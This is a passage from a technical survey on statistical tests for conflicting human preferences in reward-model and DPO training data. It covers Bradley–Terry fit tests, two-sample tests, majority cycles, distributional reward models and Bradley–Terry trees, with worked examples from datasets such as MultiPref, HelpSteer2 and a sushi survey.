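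They demonstrated the problem with 17,020 choices that 2,197 people in Denmark made between two routes with different travel times and costs. The table shows log-likelihoods for models in which people's coefficients for time and cost can be correlated.

| Distribution of tastes | Without random scale | With random scale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 | 306.7 |
| Lognormal | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 | 2.8 |

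With normally distributed tastes, the gain in fit from adding random scale could come from extra flexibility, even though it looks like overwhelming evidence for differences in scale. The random scale was lognormal, and multiplying a normal variable by a lognormal one produces a new, more flexible distribution. The product of two lognormal variables is another lognormal, so adding random scale couldn't make the model more flexible when Hess and Rose used lognormal tastes. The gain then almost disappeared, and they attribute what was left to simulation error.

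The Danish example is a convincing argument that better fit isn't evidence of scale differences. It doesn't show that all the variation comes from tastes either, since the data are compatible with many ways of dividing the variation between taste and scale.

Hess and Rose explicitly exempt models that link scale to measured characteristics, including Swait and Louviere's. When groups are known, a researcher can estimate separate coefficients for each group and check whether one set is a multiple of the other. When scale varies randomly across individuals, the researcher can't make this check without assumptions about the shape of the distributions.

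### What a reversed sign establishes

Even when the groups are known, a group whose members disagree with one another can look noisy although each member is consistent. Suppose half of a group has a coefficient of −3 for length and the other half has +1. The average coefficient is −1, but about 39% of the group will choose the longer response, which gives a fitted coefficient of about −0.45. The group looks like a less consistent version of group 1, even though half its members prefer longer responses.

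The sign of a clearly estimated coefficient is more informative. Scale is always positive, so a difference in scale can't explain why one group tends to prefer longer responses and the other shorter ones on the same pairs.

Both groups need to judge the same pairs. Louviere and colleagues warn in the *Journal of Choice Modelling* that tailoring the choices entirely to each person confounds the effects of the choices with differences between people. For example, suppose everyone likes responses of about 200 words best, but one group compares responses of 50 and 150 words while the other compares responses of 250 and 400. The first group will favour longer responses and the second will favour shorter ones, so a model with a single coefficient for length will show opposite preferences in groups with identical tastes.

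### Applying the test to reward models

A reward model has no short list of coefficients, but a developer can still give each group its own scale on a shared score:

P(A over B) = σ(λ(g) × [s(A) − s(B)]),

with λ fixed at 1 for one group and positive for the others. The comparison then involves three models: one with a shared score and equal scale, one with a shared score and a scale for each group, and one with a separate score for each group. If separate scores predict held-out choices no better than a shared score with different scales, there is no evidence that the groups' tastes differ.

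Accuracy also helps here, because multiplying scores by a positive scale can't change which response ranks first. If the separate scores rank more of each group's held-out pairs correctly than the shared score does, differences in scale can't explain the improvement.

The chi-squared cut-offs don't apply here, for the same reasons that they fail in the ordinary comparison of neural models. The developer can again get substitute cut-offs by shuffling the group labels among people and refitting all three models for each shuffle.

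Keeping the network fixed and refitting only its last layer would allow a test similar to the original, with the network's internal features in place of length and sources. But if opposite preferences about length have cancelled out in a pooled reward model, its training would have done little to make it represent length, and refitting its last layer could miss the conflict. The original language model, before any training on preferences, may be a safer source of features.

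A single internal feature of a neural network usually has no clear meaning, so a developer can adapt the coefficient plot by making each point a pair of responses. One axis shows the difference between the two responses' scores under group 1's model, and the other shows the difference under group 2's model. Points along a rising line through the origin are consistent with a difference in scale. Points in the upper-left and lower-right quadrants are pairs that the two models rank in opposite orders, and the developer can check these against new choices from both groups.

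The slope of that line depends on training as well as noise. Early stopping can leave a small group's score differences small even if its members were perfectly consistent. Estimating the scale on held-out choices, with a shared score, reduces this problem.

Fitting one scale per group can also hide a conflict confined to certain topics, just as Raj's positive slopes could hide a disagreement about politics. The developer could fit a separate multiplier for each combination of group and topic and allow it to be negative. A clearly negative value on held-out choices would point to conflict on that topic and could not be interpreted as a scale.

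### Preference strength in *MixDPO*

*MixDPO*, published in January 2026, adds random scale to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the model being trained is to produce it than the original model. To predict which of two responses is preferred, DPO multiplies the difference between their scores by a fixed number, often 0.1. *MixDPO* replaces this number with a random one, drawn from a lognormal or gamma distribution fitted during training.

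The researchers trained two small language models on three datasets and used GPT-4-Turbo to compare the results with those of models that hadn't received preference training. These are the win rates for the larger model, Pythia-2.8B.

| Dataset | DPO | *MixDPO*, lognormal | *MixDPO*, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| Community Alignment | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |

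The gamma version lost 11 points on the last dataset, which undercuts the paper's claim that modelling preference strength does not harm overall performance. The lognormal version did better than DPO on all three datasets with this model, though only its gain on PRISM was statistically significant.

Neither version can represent conflicting preferences, because both distributions produce only positive numbers. If A scores higher than B, every draw gives A more than a 50% chance of being preferred, and so does the average over draws. According to the paper's limitations section, the method models how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, rather than disagreement about what quality is.

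The paper also proposes using the variance of the learned distribution to measure how much preferences vary within a dataset. The variance was generally highest for Community Alignment and lowest for the Helpful and Harmless data, which had fewer annotators and covered a narrower range of values. But the predicted choices depend only on the random number multiplied by the score difference, so halving every score difference and doubling the random number would quadruple the variance without changing the predictions. Comparing variances across datasets can therefore mislead unless the scores are on the same scale.

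Hess and Rose's objection applies even more strongly to *MixDPO*, because it doesn't use annotators' identities and draws a new number for each comparison. It therefore can't be used to tell whether the same person is consistently more decisive than others. A wide distribution could reflect differences between people, differences between prompts, or a score that fits some comparisons badly.

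## Tests on the choices themselves: group differences, cycles and misfit

When members of two groups have judged the same pairs, a developer can compare their choices without training a reward model. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) presents a test for this. The test makes no assumption about how a group's choices on one pair relate to its choices on another, so it works even if a group's preferences don't form a ranking.

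For each pair of options, let p be the chance that a member of group 1 chooses the first option, and q the chance that a member of group 2 does. The null hypothesis is that p = q on every pair. The alternative is that the root mean square of p − q over all pairs is at least Δ.

### How the two-sample test works

Suppose X of group 1's k₁ choices on a pair went to the first option, and Y of group 2's k₂ choices did. The pair adds this amount to the test statistic, T:

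[k₁k₂ / (k₁ + k₂)] × [X(X − 1) / (k₁(k₁ − 1)) + Y(Y − 1) / (k₂(k₂ − 1)) − 2XY / (k₁k₂)].

The three terms in the second bracket estimate p², q² and 2pq, so together they estimate (p − q)². The formula estimates p² and q² by counting how often two separate choices from the same group both went to the first option. Squaring the difference between the observed shares would overestimate (p − q)² on average, because sampling error makes the shares differ even when the groups are alike. If the groups are alike, T is zero on average.

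The developer shuffles the two groups' choices within each pair and recomputes T. Like the random pseudo-groups, this shows how large T can get by chance.

In the worked example, which has only one pair, T is about 75 under conflict, −0.2 under shared noise and 1.9 under unequal intensity. Fewer than one shuffle in 200 would reach 1.9, so this test, like the likelihood-ratio test, rejects equality under unequal intensity as well as under conflict. It can't distinguish the two because the squared difference between p and q doesn't show whether they fall on opposite sides of 50%. Shares of 65% and 55% add the same amount to T, on average, as shares of 55% and 45%, although the groups conflict only in the second case.

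With two choices from each group on every pair, T reduces to the number of pairs on which both members of one group opposed both members of the other, minus half the number on which each group split one to one. Four people can divide two against two in six ways. Two of these set one group against the other and four split both groups, so T averages zero if the groups are alike. MultiPref has two crowdworkers and two experts on each pair, which is just enough data for this version.

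### How small a difference the test can detect

If there are N options and each group judges every pair k times, the mean of T grows in proportion to kN²Δ², while its random variation under the null hypothesis grows only in proportion to N. The smallest detectable Δ² is therefore proportional to 1/(kN). Going from 10 options to 40 with the same k halves the smallest detectable Δ, though the number of pairs rises from 45 to 780.

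Rastogi and colleagues found that measuring every pair separately takes around log(N)/Δ² comparisons per pair, against 1/(NΔ²) for the test. With many options, a developer can therefore learn that two groups differ long before there is enough data to tell which pairs they disagree on. Δ doesn't show this either, because it is an average over all pairs. A 60-point difference on one pair in a hundred gives a Δ of 0.06, and so does a 6-point difference on every pair.

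Each group has to judge each pair at least twice, preferably through different members, because a repeat by one person mainly shows how consistent that person is. Rastogi and colleagues prove that with only one choice per pair from each group, no test can reliably detect every difference of a given size, however many pairs there are. If both groups are evenly divided on every pair, one choice from each looks like two coin tosses. The same is true if group 1 is evenly divided but group 2 is unanimous on every pair, with no pattern to which option it favours, even though the groups then differ by 50 percentage points on every pair. A second choice from group 2 on each pair would expose the difference, because its members always agree.

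That result covers every possible difference, and widespread conflict is easier to detect than most. If two groups have the same preferences, one choice from each will match at least half the time on average. In the conflict case, where one group picks an option 80% of the time and the other picks it 20% of the time, their choices would match only 32% of the time. A match rate clearly below one half is therefore evidence of conflict. But the rate will usually be above one half when groups conflict on a few pairs and agree on the rest, so it would not reveal that conflict.

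### Sushi preferences by age, gender and region

Rastogi and colleagues applied their test to a survey with 5,000 rankings of the same ten types of sushi and 5,000 rankings of ten types drawn from a list of 100. They broke each ranking into pairwise choices. Because choices from one person's ranking are related, they shuffled whole rankings between the groups rather than single choices.

In both sets of rankings, the test found significant differences between men and women, between people over and under 30, and between people from the east and west of Japan, whether the researchers grouped them by current or childhood home. The groups' preferences therefore differ, but they may differ only in intensity or scale.

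A test can also reject because of how researchers collected the choices. Six crowdsourcing experiments randomly assigned workers to compare items directly or rate them one at a time, on tasks that included judging distances between cities and the quality of advertising taglines. Rastogi and colleagues converted the ratings to comparisons and found that the two sets differed (p = 0.003). The p-value may be too low, because they shuffled comparisons individually in this test even though each worker supplied about six. Even so, a developer shouldn't compare one group's ratings with another group's direct choices and attribute the difference to taste.

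### Testing the fit of a Bradley–Terry model

A developer can test whether one set of scores could have produced the choices even if nobody recorded who made them. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. If 75% of people choose A over B and 75% choose B over C, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. The model then fits only if the odds of A over C are 9 to 1, meaning that 90% choose A.

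Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, turned this into a formal test. Let w be the exponential of an option's score. A Bradley–Terry model then requires that

(share choosing A over B) × [w(A) + w(B)] = w(A)

for every pair. The test estimates the weights from a random walk that moves more often towards preferred options, and adds up the squared gaps between the two sides. Like the two-sample test, it corrects for sampling error by using pairs of choices, so it needs at least two comparisons per pair. When people have compared every pair, the smallest detectable misfit is proportional to 1/√(kN), the same rate as for the two-sample test. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, extended the method to models that replace the logistic function with another curve, and found the same rate.

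Misfit has many causes besides conflict. Suppose half the annotators always rank A above B above C, and the other half toss a coin each time. Then 75% of choices favor the higher-ranked option on all three pairs. But given 75% for A over B and for B over C, the model implies 90% for A over C. The best-fitting scores predict 68%, 68% and 82%. With enough data the test would reject the model, although no group prefers C to A and the model ranks the options correctly.

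Makur and Singh give the example of home advantage in sport, which a model with one score per team can't represent. Annotators who favour whichever response appears on the left could cause a similar misfit. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) tested the results of nine American professional basketball seasons and rejected the assumption of one score per team in all of them, with a p-value of 0.0002 or lower in eight seasons and 0.045 in the other. Basketball results don't depend on annotators' tastes, so conflicting preferences can't explain this misfit. Perhaps some teams match up unusually well against particular opponents.

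Singh and Davidov also show that, for numerical outcomes such as winning margins, a misfit appears only in sets of three options whose margins don't add up. If A beats B by 5 and B beats C by 5, then A should beat C by 10. Detecting a violation requires data on all three pairs. In the earlier example with answers X, Y and Z, nobody compared X with Y, so there was no misfit to find. Much of the data for reward models is sparser still, because each response appears in only one pair. A model with a free score for each response can fit any data of this kind.

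### Majority cycles

A cycle is an extreme misfit in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce it, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

Conflict can produce a cycle even if every individual has a consistent ranking. Take three groups of equal size:

- Group 1 ranks A above B above C.
- Group 2 ranks B above C above A.
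- Group 3 ranks C above A above B.

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, each time with a two-thirds majority. Every option does equally well overall, so the fitted scores are equal and the model predicts 50% on every pair.

A good fit without cycles doesn't rule out conflict. Suppose there are two equal groups, one ranking A above B above C and the other ranking C above B above A. They disagree on every pair, but the pooled choices split 50–50 on each pair, so a Bradley–Terry model with equal scores fits them perfectly. The two-sample test would detect the difference, but it requires knowing who belongs to which group.

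| Population | Share choosing A over B, B over C, A over C | Best Bradley–Terry prediction | Cycle? | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal groups, rotated rankings | 67%, 67%, 33% | 50%, 50%, 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Two equal groups, opposite rankings | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50%, 50%, 50% | No | Yes |
| Opposite rankings, groups of 60% and 40% | 60%, 60%, 60% | 57%, 57%, 63% | No | Yes |
| Half share a ranking, half toss coins | 75%, 75%, 75% | 68%, 68%, 82% | No | No |

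The third row illustrates a general limit of looking for cycles. If there are two groups and everyone always follows their own group's ranking, the larger group wins every vote, so the majorities follow its ranking and form no cycle.

Cycles can also occur without conflict. Suppose three answers rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on brevity, and C, A, B on tone, the same rotation as in the groups' rankings. Anyone who picks the answer that is better on more qualities will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A population of such people would produce a cycle even though they all agreed with each other. To distinguish this from conflict, a developer needs the same person's choices on all three pairs.

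Finding no cycle in a sample is weak evidence that none exists. According to Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, the usual tests assume there is no cycle, so a failure to reject that assumption may only reflect a lack of data. Toyoda's test instead assumes there is a cycle. For every set of three options, it measures how strongly the choices contradict a cycle in each direction, and the smallest of these values is the test statistic. A statistic above about 4.23 rejects the assumption of a cycle at the 5% level, however many options there are. With three options and observed majorities of exactly 60% in a consistent order, reaching that threshold takes about 105 comparisons of each pair.

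### Cycle rates in the TASTE dataset

Counting cycles doesn't require group labels, which makes it an appealing way to look for hidden groups. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) used it on professional designers' judgements of posters, logos and other graphics made by four image generators. Two panels of five designers covered nine criteria between them, with 80 prompts for each criterion. Each designer compared all six pairs of images for a prompt, and the researchers converted those choices into a ranking of the four images.

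If five people rank four images at random, their majority votes contain a cycle about 21.1% of the time, or on about 17 prompts out of 80. Zhu and colleagues reason that a weak shared ranking with noise should produce fewer cycles than this, and that factions with different tastes should produce more.

| Panel and criterion | Prompts with a cycle (of 80) | Average rank correlation between designers | p, if below 0.05 |
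|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics: overall preference | 12 | 0.16 | |
| Aesthetics: mood and tone | 10 | 0.15 | |
| Aesthetics: visual hierarchy | 7 | 0.13 | 0.006 |
| Aesthetics: colour harmony | 11 | 0.10 | |
| Aesthetics: typography | 6 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| Descriptions: overall preference | 12 | 0.16 | |
| Descriptions: colour accuracy | 9 | 0.14 | 0.028 |
| Descriptions: spatial accuracy | 12 | 0.18 | |
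| Descriptions: typography | 5 | 0.22 | 0.0005 |

All nine rates were below 21.1%, four of them significantly. The designers agreed more than expected by chance on every criterion. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the results rule out factions, and that one model for everybody should work better than a mixture of models. They recommend running the same check on any new preference dataset.

The low cycle rates are good evidence against random answers, but they don't rule out factions. The paper asserts without proof that factions raise the cycle rate. Whether they do depends on how many there are and how their rankings relate. With the three rotated rankings above, 37% of randomly drawn panels of five would produce a cycle, compared with 7% if people ranked three options at random. With two factions whose members answer consistently, the rate is zero, because a panel of five always has at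 least three members from one faction, and they decide every vote.

The rank correlations count against two exactly opposed factions. A consistent three-to-two split between opposite rankings would give an average correlation of −0.2, and all nine averages were positive. But the factions could have unrelated tastes instead of opposite ones. If three designers shared one taste and two shared an unrelated one, the average correlation would be about 0.4 and there would still be no cycles. Some inconsistency in their answers would lower the correlation and introduce a few cycles, and the results could then look much like TASTE.

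The sushi survey is another reason for caution. Zhu and colleagues used it as a reference and found cycles in 10.7% of samples of the same size, about half the random rate. Rastogi and colleagues found differences by age, gender and region in the same survey. Those may be differences in intensity, but a low cycle rate evidently doesn't mean that groups are alike.

Five people also cannot represent a small faction well. In the aesthetics panel, the same designer was in the pair that disagreed most on each of the five criteria. In the descriptions panel, this was true of one designer on three of the four criteria. Zhu and colleagues treat these two as individual outliers, but a lone dissenter on a panel of five could equally come from a group that makes up a fifth of the profession. Such a dissenter would add no cycles if the other four agreed.

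## Reward models that predict disagreement

Many preference datasets contain only one judgment of each pair, but the tests on the choices themselves need more. Researchers have therefore trained reward models to predict, from the text alone, how much people will differ over a response. Such a model gives each response a distribution of scores instead of the single score an ordinary reward model gives. A wide distribution should indicate to the developer that people disagree.

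### How a model learns a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning in 2023, in two versions. In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. The predicted chance of choosing A is the chance that a score drawn at random for A is higher than one drawn for B:

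P(A over B) = Φ([μ(A) − μ(B)] / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve much like the logistic function. The loss is the same as for an ordinary reward model, but with this probability in place of the logistic one.

The categorical version outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. To predict the probability that someone chooses response A over response B, it adds the probability that A scores higher to half the probability of a tie. The distribution of scores for a response can have two peaks, which suits a response that some people love and others hate.

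Comparing a response with several others can separate its μ from its σ, which a single comparison can't do. Suppose a weak response has a mean of −2, a strong one has a mean of +2, and both have a σ of 0.7. A middling response with a mean of 0 and the same σ will beat the weak one 98% of the time and the strong one 2% of the time. If people disagree more about the middling response and its σ is 2, the figures become 83% and 17%. A Bradley–Terry model can't fit all of these percentages because it gives each response only one score. In most data for language models, however, each response appears in only one pair, so the network has to infer the spread from similar responses.

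To summarise a whole dataset, the paper borrows r² from regression:

r² = variance of μ across responses / (variance of μ across responses + average σ²).

An r² near 1 means that the responses account for nearly all the variation in scores. The paper attributes the remaining variation to hidden context. In the worked example, the mean-and-variance model has an r² of about 0.04 in all three cases because the pooled choices are identical.

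### Two instructions in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, where they knew the hidden context. Annotators had picked the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. These two criteria conflict when a user asks for something dangerous, since a refusal is harmless but unhelpful. The researchers trained models on each half and on both together, without indicating which criterion applied.

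| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

With both versions of the method, r² was lowest on the combined data, as expected if the method detects conflicting instructions. But the conflict was between two definitions of a better response, not between two groups of people. Mixing any two sources might also lower r² somewhat, so a useful control would combine two datasets labelled under the same instruction.

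The table also shows why no single value of r² can indicate conflict. On the same helpfulness data, one version gives 0.89 and the other 0.63. Harmlessness has a lower r² than helpfulness even though each used one instruction, perhaps because harm is harder to judge. As defined, r² also counts differences in average score between prompts. These differences don't affect choices between responses to the same prompt, so two models with identical predictions can have different values of r².

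To test the models on individual responses, the researchers collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and paired a harmful answer to each with a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, and the categorical model did so 32% of the time when it ranked answers by the mean of each distribution. Ranking by the bottom 1% of each distribution instead reduced the categorical model's rate to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The harmful answers evidently tended to have wide distributions. But this ranking penalises every wide distribution, so it could have worked even if something other than conflicting preferences made them wide.

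### Detecting disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues tried the approach on disagreements between people, using the individual annotations in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained separate models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each.

They first tested whether ordinary reward models are less decisive on disputed pairs. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's average ratings or majority labels, scored each response. The two scores differed by an average of 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed on a preference, and 1.34 where they had significant preferences on both sides. The paper describes the gaps on disputed and agreed pairs as similar. Across all disputed pairs, though, the average gap was 1.22, about halfway between the averages for agreed preferences and agreed ties (0.86). A language model judging MultiPref pairs was less sensitive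 to disagreement, picking a winner on 74% of disputed pairs and 73% of agreed ones.

The researchers then tested how well each model could pick out pairs with significant preferences on both sides. They measured this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen disputed pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen undisputed one. AUROC is 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 for a perfect one.

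For ordinary models, the researchers treated a smaller gap between the responses' scores as a sign of disagreement. For mean-and-variance models, they also considered the two standard deviations, with a weight tuned on 500 other pairs. They tested both the original version of these models and a revised one that learns from how annotators split between ties, slight preferences and significant preferences. They also trained a classifier to predict the distribution of HelpSteer2's ratings from 1 to 5, and calculated its disagreement score by multiplying the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5.

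| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 65.1% | 0.494 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 63.8% | 0.400 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Bradley–Terry, majority votes | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all annotations | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
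| Original mean-and-variance | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Revised mean-and-variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | Not applicable | Not applicable | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The paper's headline improvement of 0.16 in AUROC is the gain of the best distributional model on each dataset over the better Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data. On HelpSteer2, the best model is the rating classifier, and the revised mean-and-variance model improved on Bradley–Terry by only 0.09. If 11% of the MultiPref test pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 test pairs were strongly disputed, as in the full datasets, each AUROC has a 95% margin of error of about 0.07 or 0.08.

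For the ordinary models, an AUROC below 0.5 means that disputed pairs tended to have larger score gaps than the pairs used for comparison. Treating a large gap as a sign of disagreement would turn Nemotron's 0.400 into 0.600, close to the revised model's 0.615. A developer would have to use separate data to decide whether large or small gaps indicate disagreement, as the researchers did to tune their weight. Still, the result suggests that people disagree strongly about responses that differ a lot, and that an ordinary score gap partly reflects this.

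Richer training labels may explain much of the improvement too. The original version of distributional preference learning, which uses only each annotator's choice of response, had an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2. Its accuracy was also far below that of the other models, at 53% and 57%.

### Successors in 2026

A weakness in the mean-and-variance loss is that multiplying every μ and σ by the same positive number leaves the predictions unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* and propose that, for some responses, the developer also record whether the quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and +1. If 84% of judgments put a response above the low threshold and 16% above the high one, its mean is 0 and its σ is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%,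 the mean is still 0 but σ is 2.

In experiments, the plain mean-and-variance model performed about as well as Bradley–Terry, and its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated. After training on MultiPref, it scored 73% on RewardBench, compared with 78% to 82% for models that used the threshold labels. But those labels came from another reward model or from a language model acting as judge, so some of the improvement probably reflects this extra guidance. A large standard deviation may also mean only that the judge's scores were hard to predict.

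*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that assumes no particular shape for the distribution. The model starts with random noise and refines it, step by step, into a score for the response. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of scores, which may fall into several clusters. On HelpSteer2, the samples formed separate clusters for 37.6% of responses whose human helpfulness ratings were at most one point apart. The figure was 55.5% where the ratings were at least two points apart, and 63.2% where they included both low and high ratings.

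The model produces separate clusters more often when raters disagree, but it would be a weak detector of disagreement. Ratings were at least two points apart for about 53% of the responses for which it produced separate clusters, compared with 43% of all responses.

Predicting disagreement from text seems hard in general. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a moderate correlation between predicted and observed variance across its datasets. Models often underestimated disagreement on the items where annotators took opposing sides, which a developer most wants to find.

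### Why high variance doesn't establish conflict

A model could perfectly predict how much people's answers vary without showing why they vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues include inconsistent judgment in their definition of hidden context. In their synthetic test, some options scored high half the time and zero the other half. The models correctly predicted a wide spread of scores for those options, and the paper notes that the spread could come from irrational choices or an unobserved variable.

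In the human ratings studied by Wang and colleagues, 24.3% of responses had polarised helpfulness ratings, with both low and high scores, and 24.2% had polarised correctness ratings. People may reasonably want different kinds of help, but a factual answer is usually right or wrong whoever reads it. Many of the polarised correctness ratings probably come from annotators who missed an error or were unsure how much it mattered. A response that is hard to check can therefore have two clusters of ratings even if all the annotators want the same thing.

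The mean-and-variance loss treats the scores of A and B as independent, although the same person judges both. Suppose two long answers are identical except that one contains an error. Half of the annotators like long answers and score both 2 points higher, while the other half dislike them and score both 2 points lower. Everyone scores the correct answer 1 point above the other. Each answer's scores then have a standard deviation of 2, but everyone prefers the correct answer. Treating the scores as independent would give the correct answer only a 64% chance of being preferred, and a developer who added the two standard deviations would flag the pair as divisive.

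The independent model instead underestimates the spread in people's score differences if those who like a long answer dislike the short alternative. With a σ of 2 for each response, the differences have a standard deviation of 4, but the model assumes 2.8.

Zhang and colleagues partly correct for this by estimating the correlation between the two scores from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. This misses cases like the two long answers, which nobody would call a tie even though their scores are closely related. The estimate also can't be negative, so it can't represent people who like one response because they dislike the other kind. They use the estimate only in training, so it isn't part of the score that flags disputed pairs.

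*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* avoids the independence assumption by training several complete reward functions. It weights them so that, for responses A and B, the weighted share of functions that score A higher matches the share of annotators who prefer A. One function can then penalise all long answers while another rewards them. The paper doesn't claim that these functions correspond to real groups, since infinitely many mixtures of preferences could produce the same shares.

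**Equal means can explain an even split.** If equally large groups conflict and their choices split 50–50, the loss is lowest when μ(A) = μ(B), and every σ then fits that pair equally well. The loss on this pair therefore doesn't favor a wide spread, however firmly the groups disagree. With the original 62% split, a difference in means of 0.43 fits if both standard deviations are 1, and 4.3 fits if both are 10.

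*Judging with Confidence* (2025) fine-tunes language models to predict the full distribution of human preferences, which is useful for knowing when a verdict is contested. But this prediction can't distinguish the three cases in the worked example, because the correct split is 62% to 38% in all of them.

### Choosing pairs to investigate

A variance score is still useful for deciding where to collect more data. HelpSteer2's rating classifier has an AUROC of 0.648. With that AUROC, if 15% of pairs are strongly disputed and the disagreement scores of disputed and agreed pairs follow normal distributions with equal spread, about 30% of the top-scoring tenth will be disputed. Examining those pairs first would find disputes about twice as fast as picking pairs at random.

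Zhang and colleagues used their classifier on WildBench, a chatbot test built from real users' prompts. They ranked the prompts by predicted disagreement and read the top 50. For 21 of these, some chatbots complied while others refused, and eight were ambiguous. Reading 50 random prompts as well would have shown how much the ranking helped.

After selecting some pairs, a developer can separate stable disagreement from wavering by asking the same people about them again. Saravanan and colleagues prove that half of τ equals the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. In the worked example, two different people disagree 47% of the time in all three cases. If people waver at their group's rate, one person asked twice gives different answers 32% of the time in the conflict case and 47% in the other two.

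A developer needs group labels to tell whether a stable disagreement follows group lines. *Whose Gold?* found that most experts and most crowdworkers chose opposite winners in about one in eleven comparisons on a subset of MultiPref. A variance score can't identify those comparisons because it doesn't use who gave each answer. The dataset has only two experts and two crowdworkers per comparison, so the developer would also need more annotators to confirm a conflict on any particular comparison.

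The sample should include some randomly chosen pairs with low predicted variance. Otherwise, the developer will never find the conflicts that the model missed, and will overestimate how common disagreement is in the whole dataset.

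## Finding groups that were not specified in advance

Tests that compare known groups can only find conflicts between the groups a developer chose. If young and old people want opposite things, comparing men with women may not reveal it. Developers often know several traits of the annotators but not which traits matter. Sometimes the data include only which choices came from the same person.

### Bradley–Terry trees

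Strobl and colleagues' method works with data that include characteristics such as age and gender. It starts with one pooled Bradley–Terry model and looks for a characteristic along which the model's errors change systematically.

1. Fit the model to everybody's choices.
2. For each person, compute the gradient of their log-likelihood at the fitted scores. For each option, this is the number of times the person chose it minus the number the model expected, which is a sum of signed residuals.
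3. Put the people in order of a characteristic, such as age, and add up their gradients from the youngest to the oldest.
4. Test whether this running sum strays further from zero than chance would explain. Do the same for the other characteristics. The model doesn't need refitting, because only the order of the people changes.
5. Take the characteristic with the smallest p-value, split the sample where two separate models fit best, and start again within each part. Stop when no test is significant or the parts are too small.

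The running sum always ends at zero because the residuals cancel at the best fit. If preferences don't depend on age, the sum fluctuates randomly before reaching the end. If younger people choose an option more often than predicted and older people less often, the sum rises and then falls back to zero.

Suppose that each of the 1,000 choices in the worked example came from a different person, and that group 1 consists of the 700 youngest. In the conflict case, the running sum for A climbs to +126 and then falls to zero. Under unequal intensity it reaches only +21. The test statistic for a numerical characteristic is

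S = the largest value of W(t)² / [t(1 − t)],

where t is the fraction of people counted so far and W(t) is the running sum divided by its typical size. At the 700th person, this gives about 321 under conflict and 8.9 under unequal intensity, close to the likelihood-ratio statistics of 327 and 8.8. But the developer has searched every possible split for the largest value, so the 5% cut-off rises from 3.84 to about 9. The search leaves unequal intensity on the borderline and hardly affects the conflict case.

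For a characteristic with unordered categories, the test compares the sums within each category. Either way, the test responds to any difference in scores, so a tree can separate people who differ only in intensity or scale.

### Four groups in the Tübingen study

For the 192 people who judged photographs of six contestants, Strobl and colleagues tested five characteristics. The p-values allow for the number of tests.

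| Characteristic | Test statistic | p |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32.4 | 0.0008 |
| Watched the season regularly | 19.8 | 0.007 |
| Gender | 17.1 | 0.02 |
| Knew the women or the show | 12.6 | 0.13 |
| Had seen the final or knew who won | 6.8 | 0.75 |

The tree first split people by age, at 52, the cutoff that fit best. The researchers had recruited equal numbers of people above and below 30, so a comparison planned in advance would probably have used 30. Among people aged 52 or younger, the tree then separated regular viewers from the others (p = 0.017), and split those others into men and women (p = 0.007).

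The paper reports the exponential of each contestant's score, from which one can calculate the predicted choices on any pair. Two pairs show reversals.

| Group | People | Favourite | Choosing Anni over Anja | Choosing Barbara over Hana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 52, regular viewers | 35 | Hana | 77% | 33% |
| Up to 52, other men | 71 | Hana | 52% | 40% |
| Up to 52, other women | 56 | Barbara | 68% | 63% |
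| Over 52 | 30 | Barbara | 22% | 63% |

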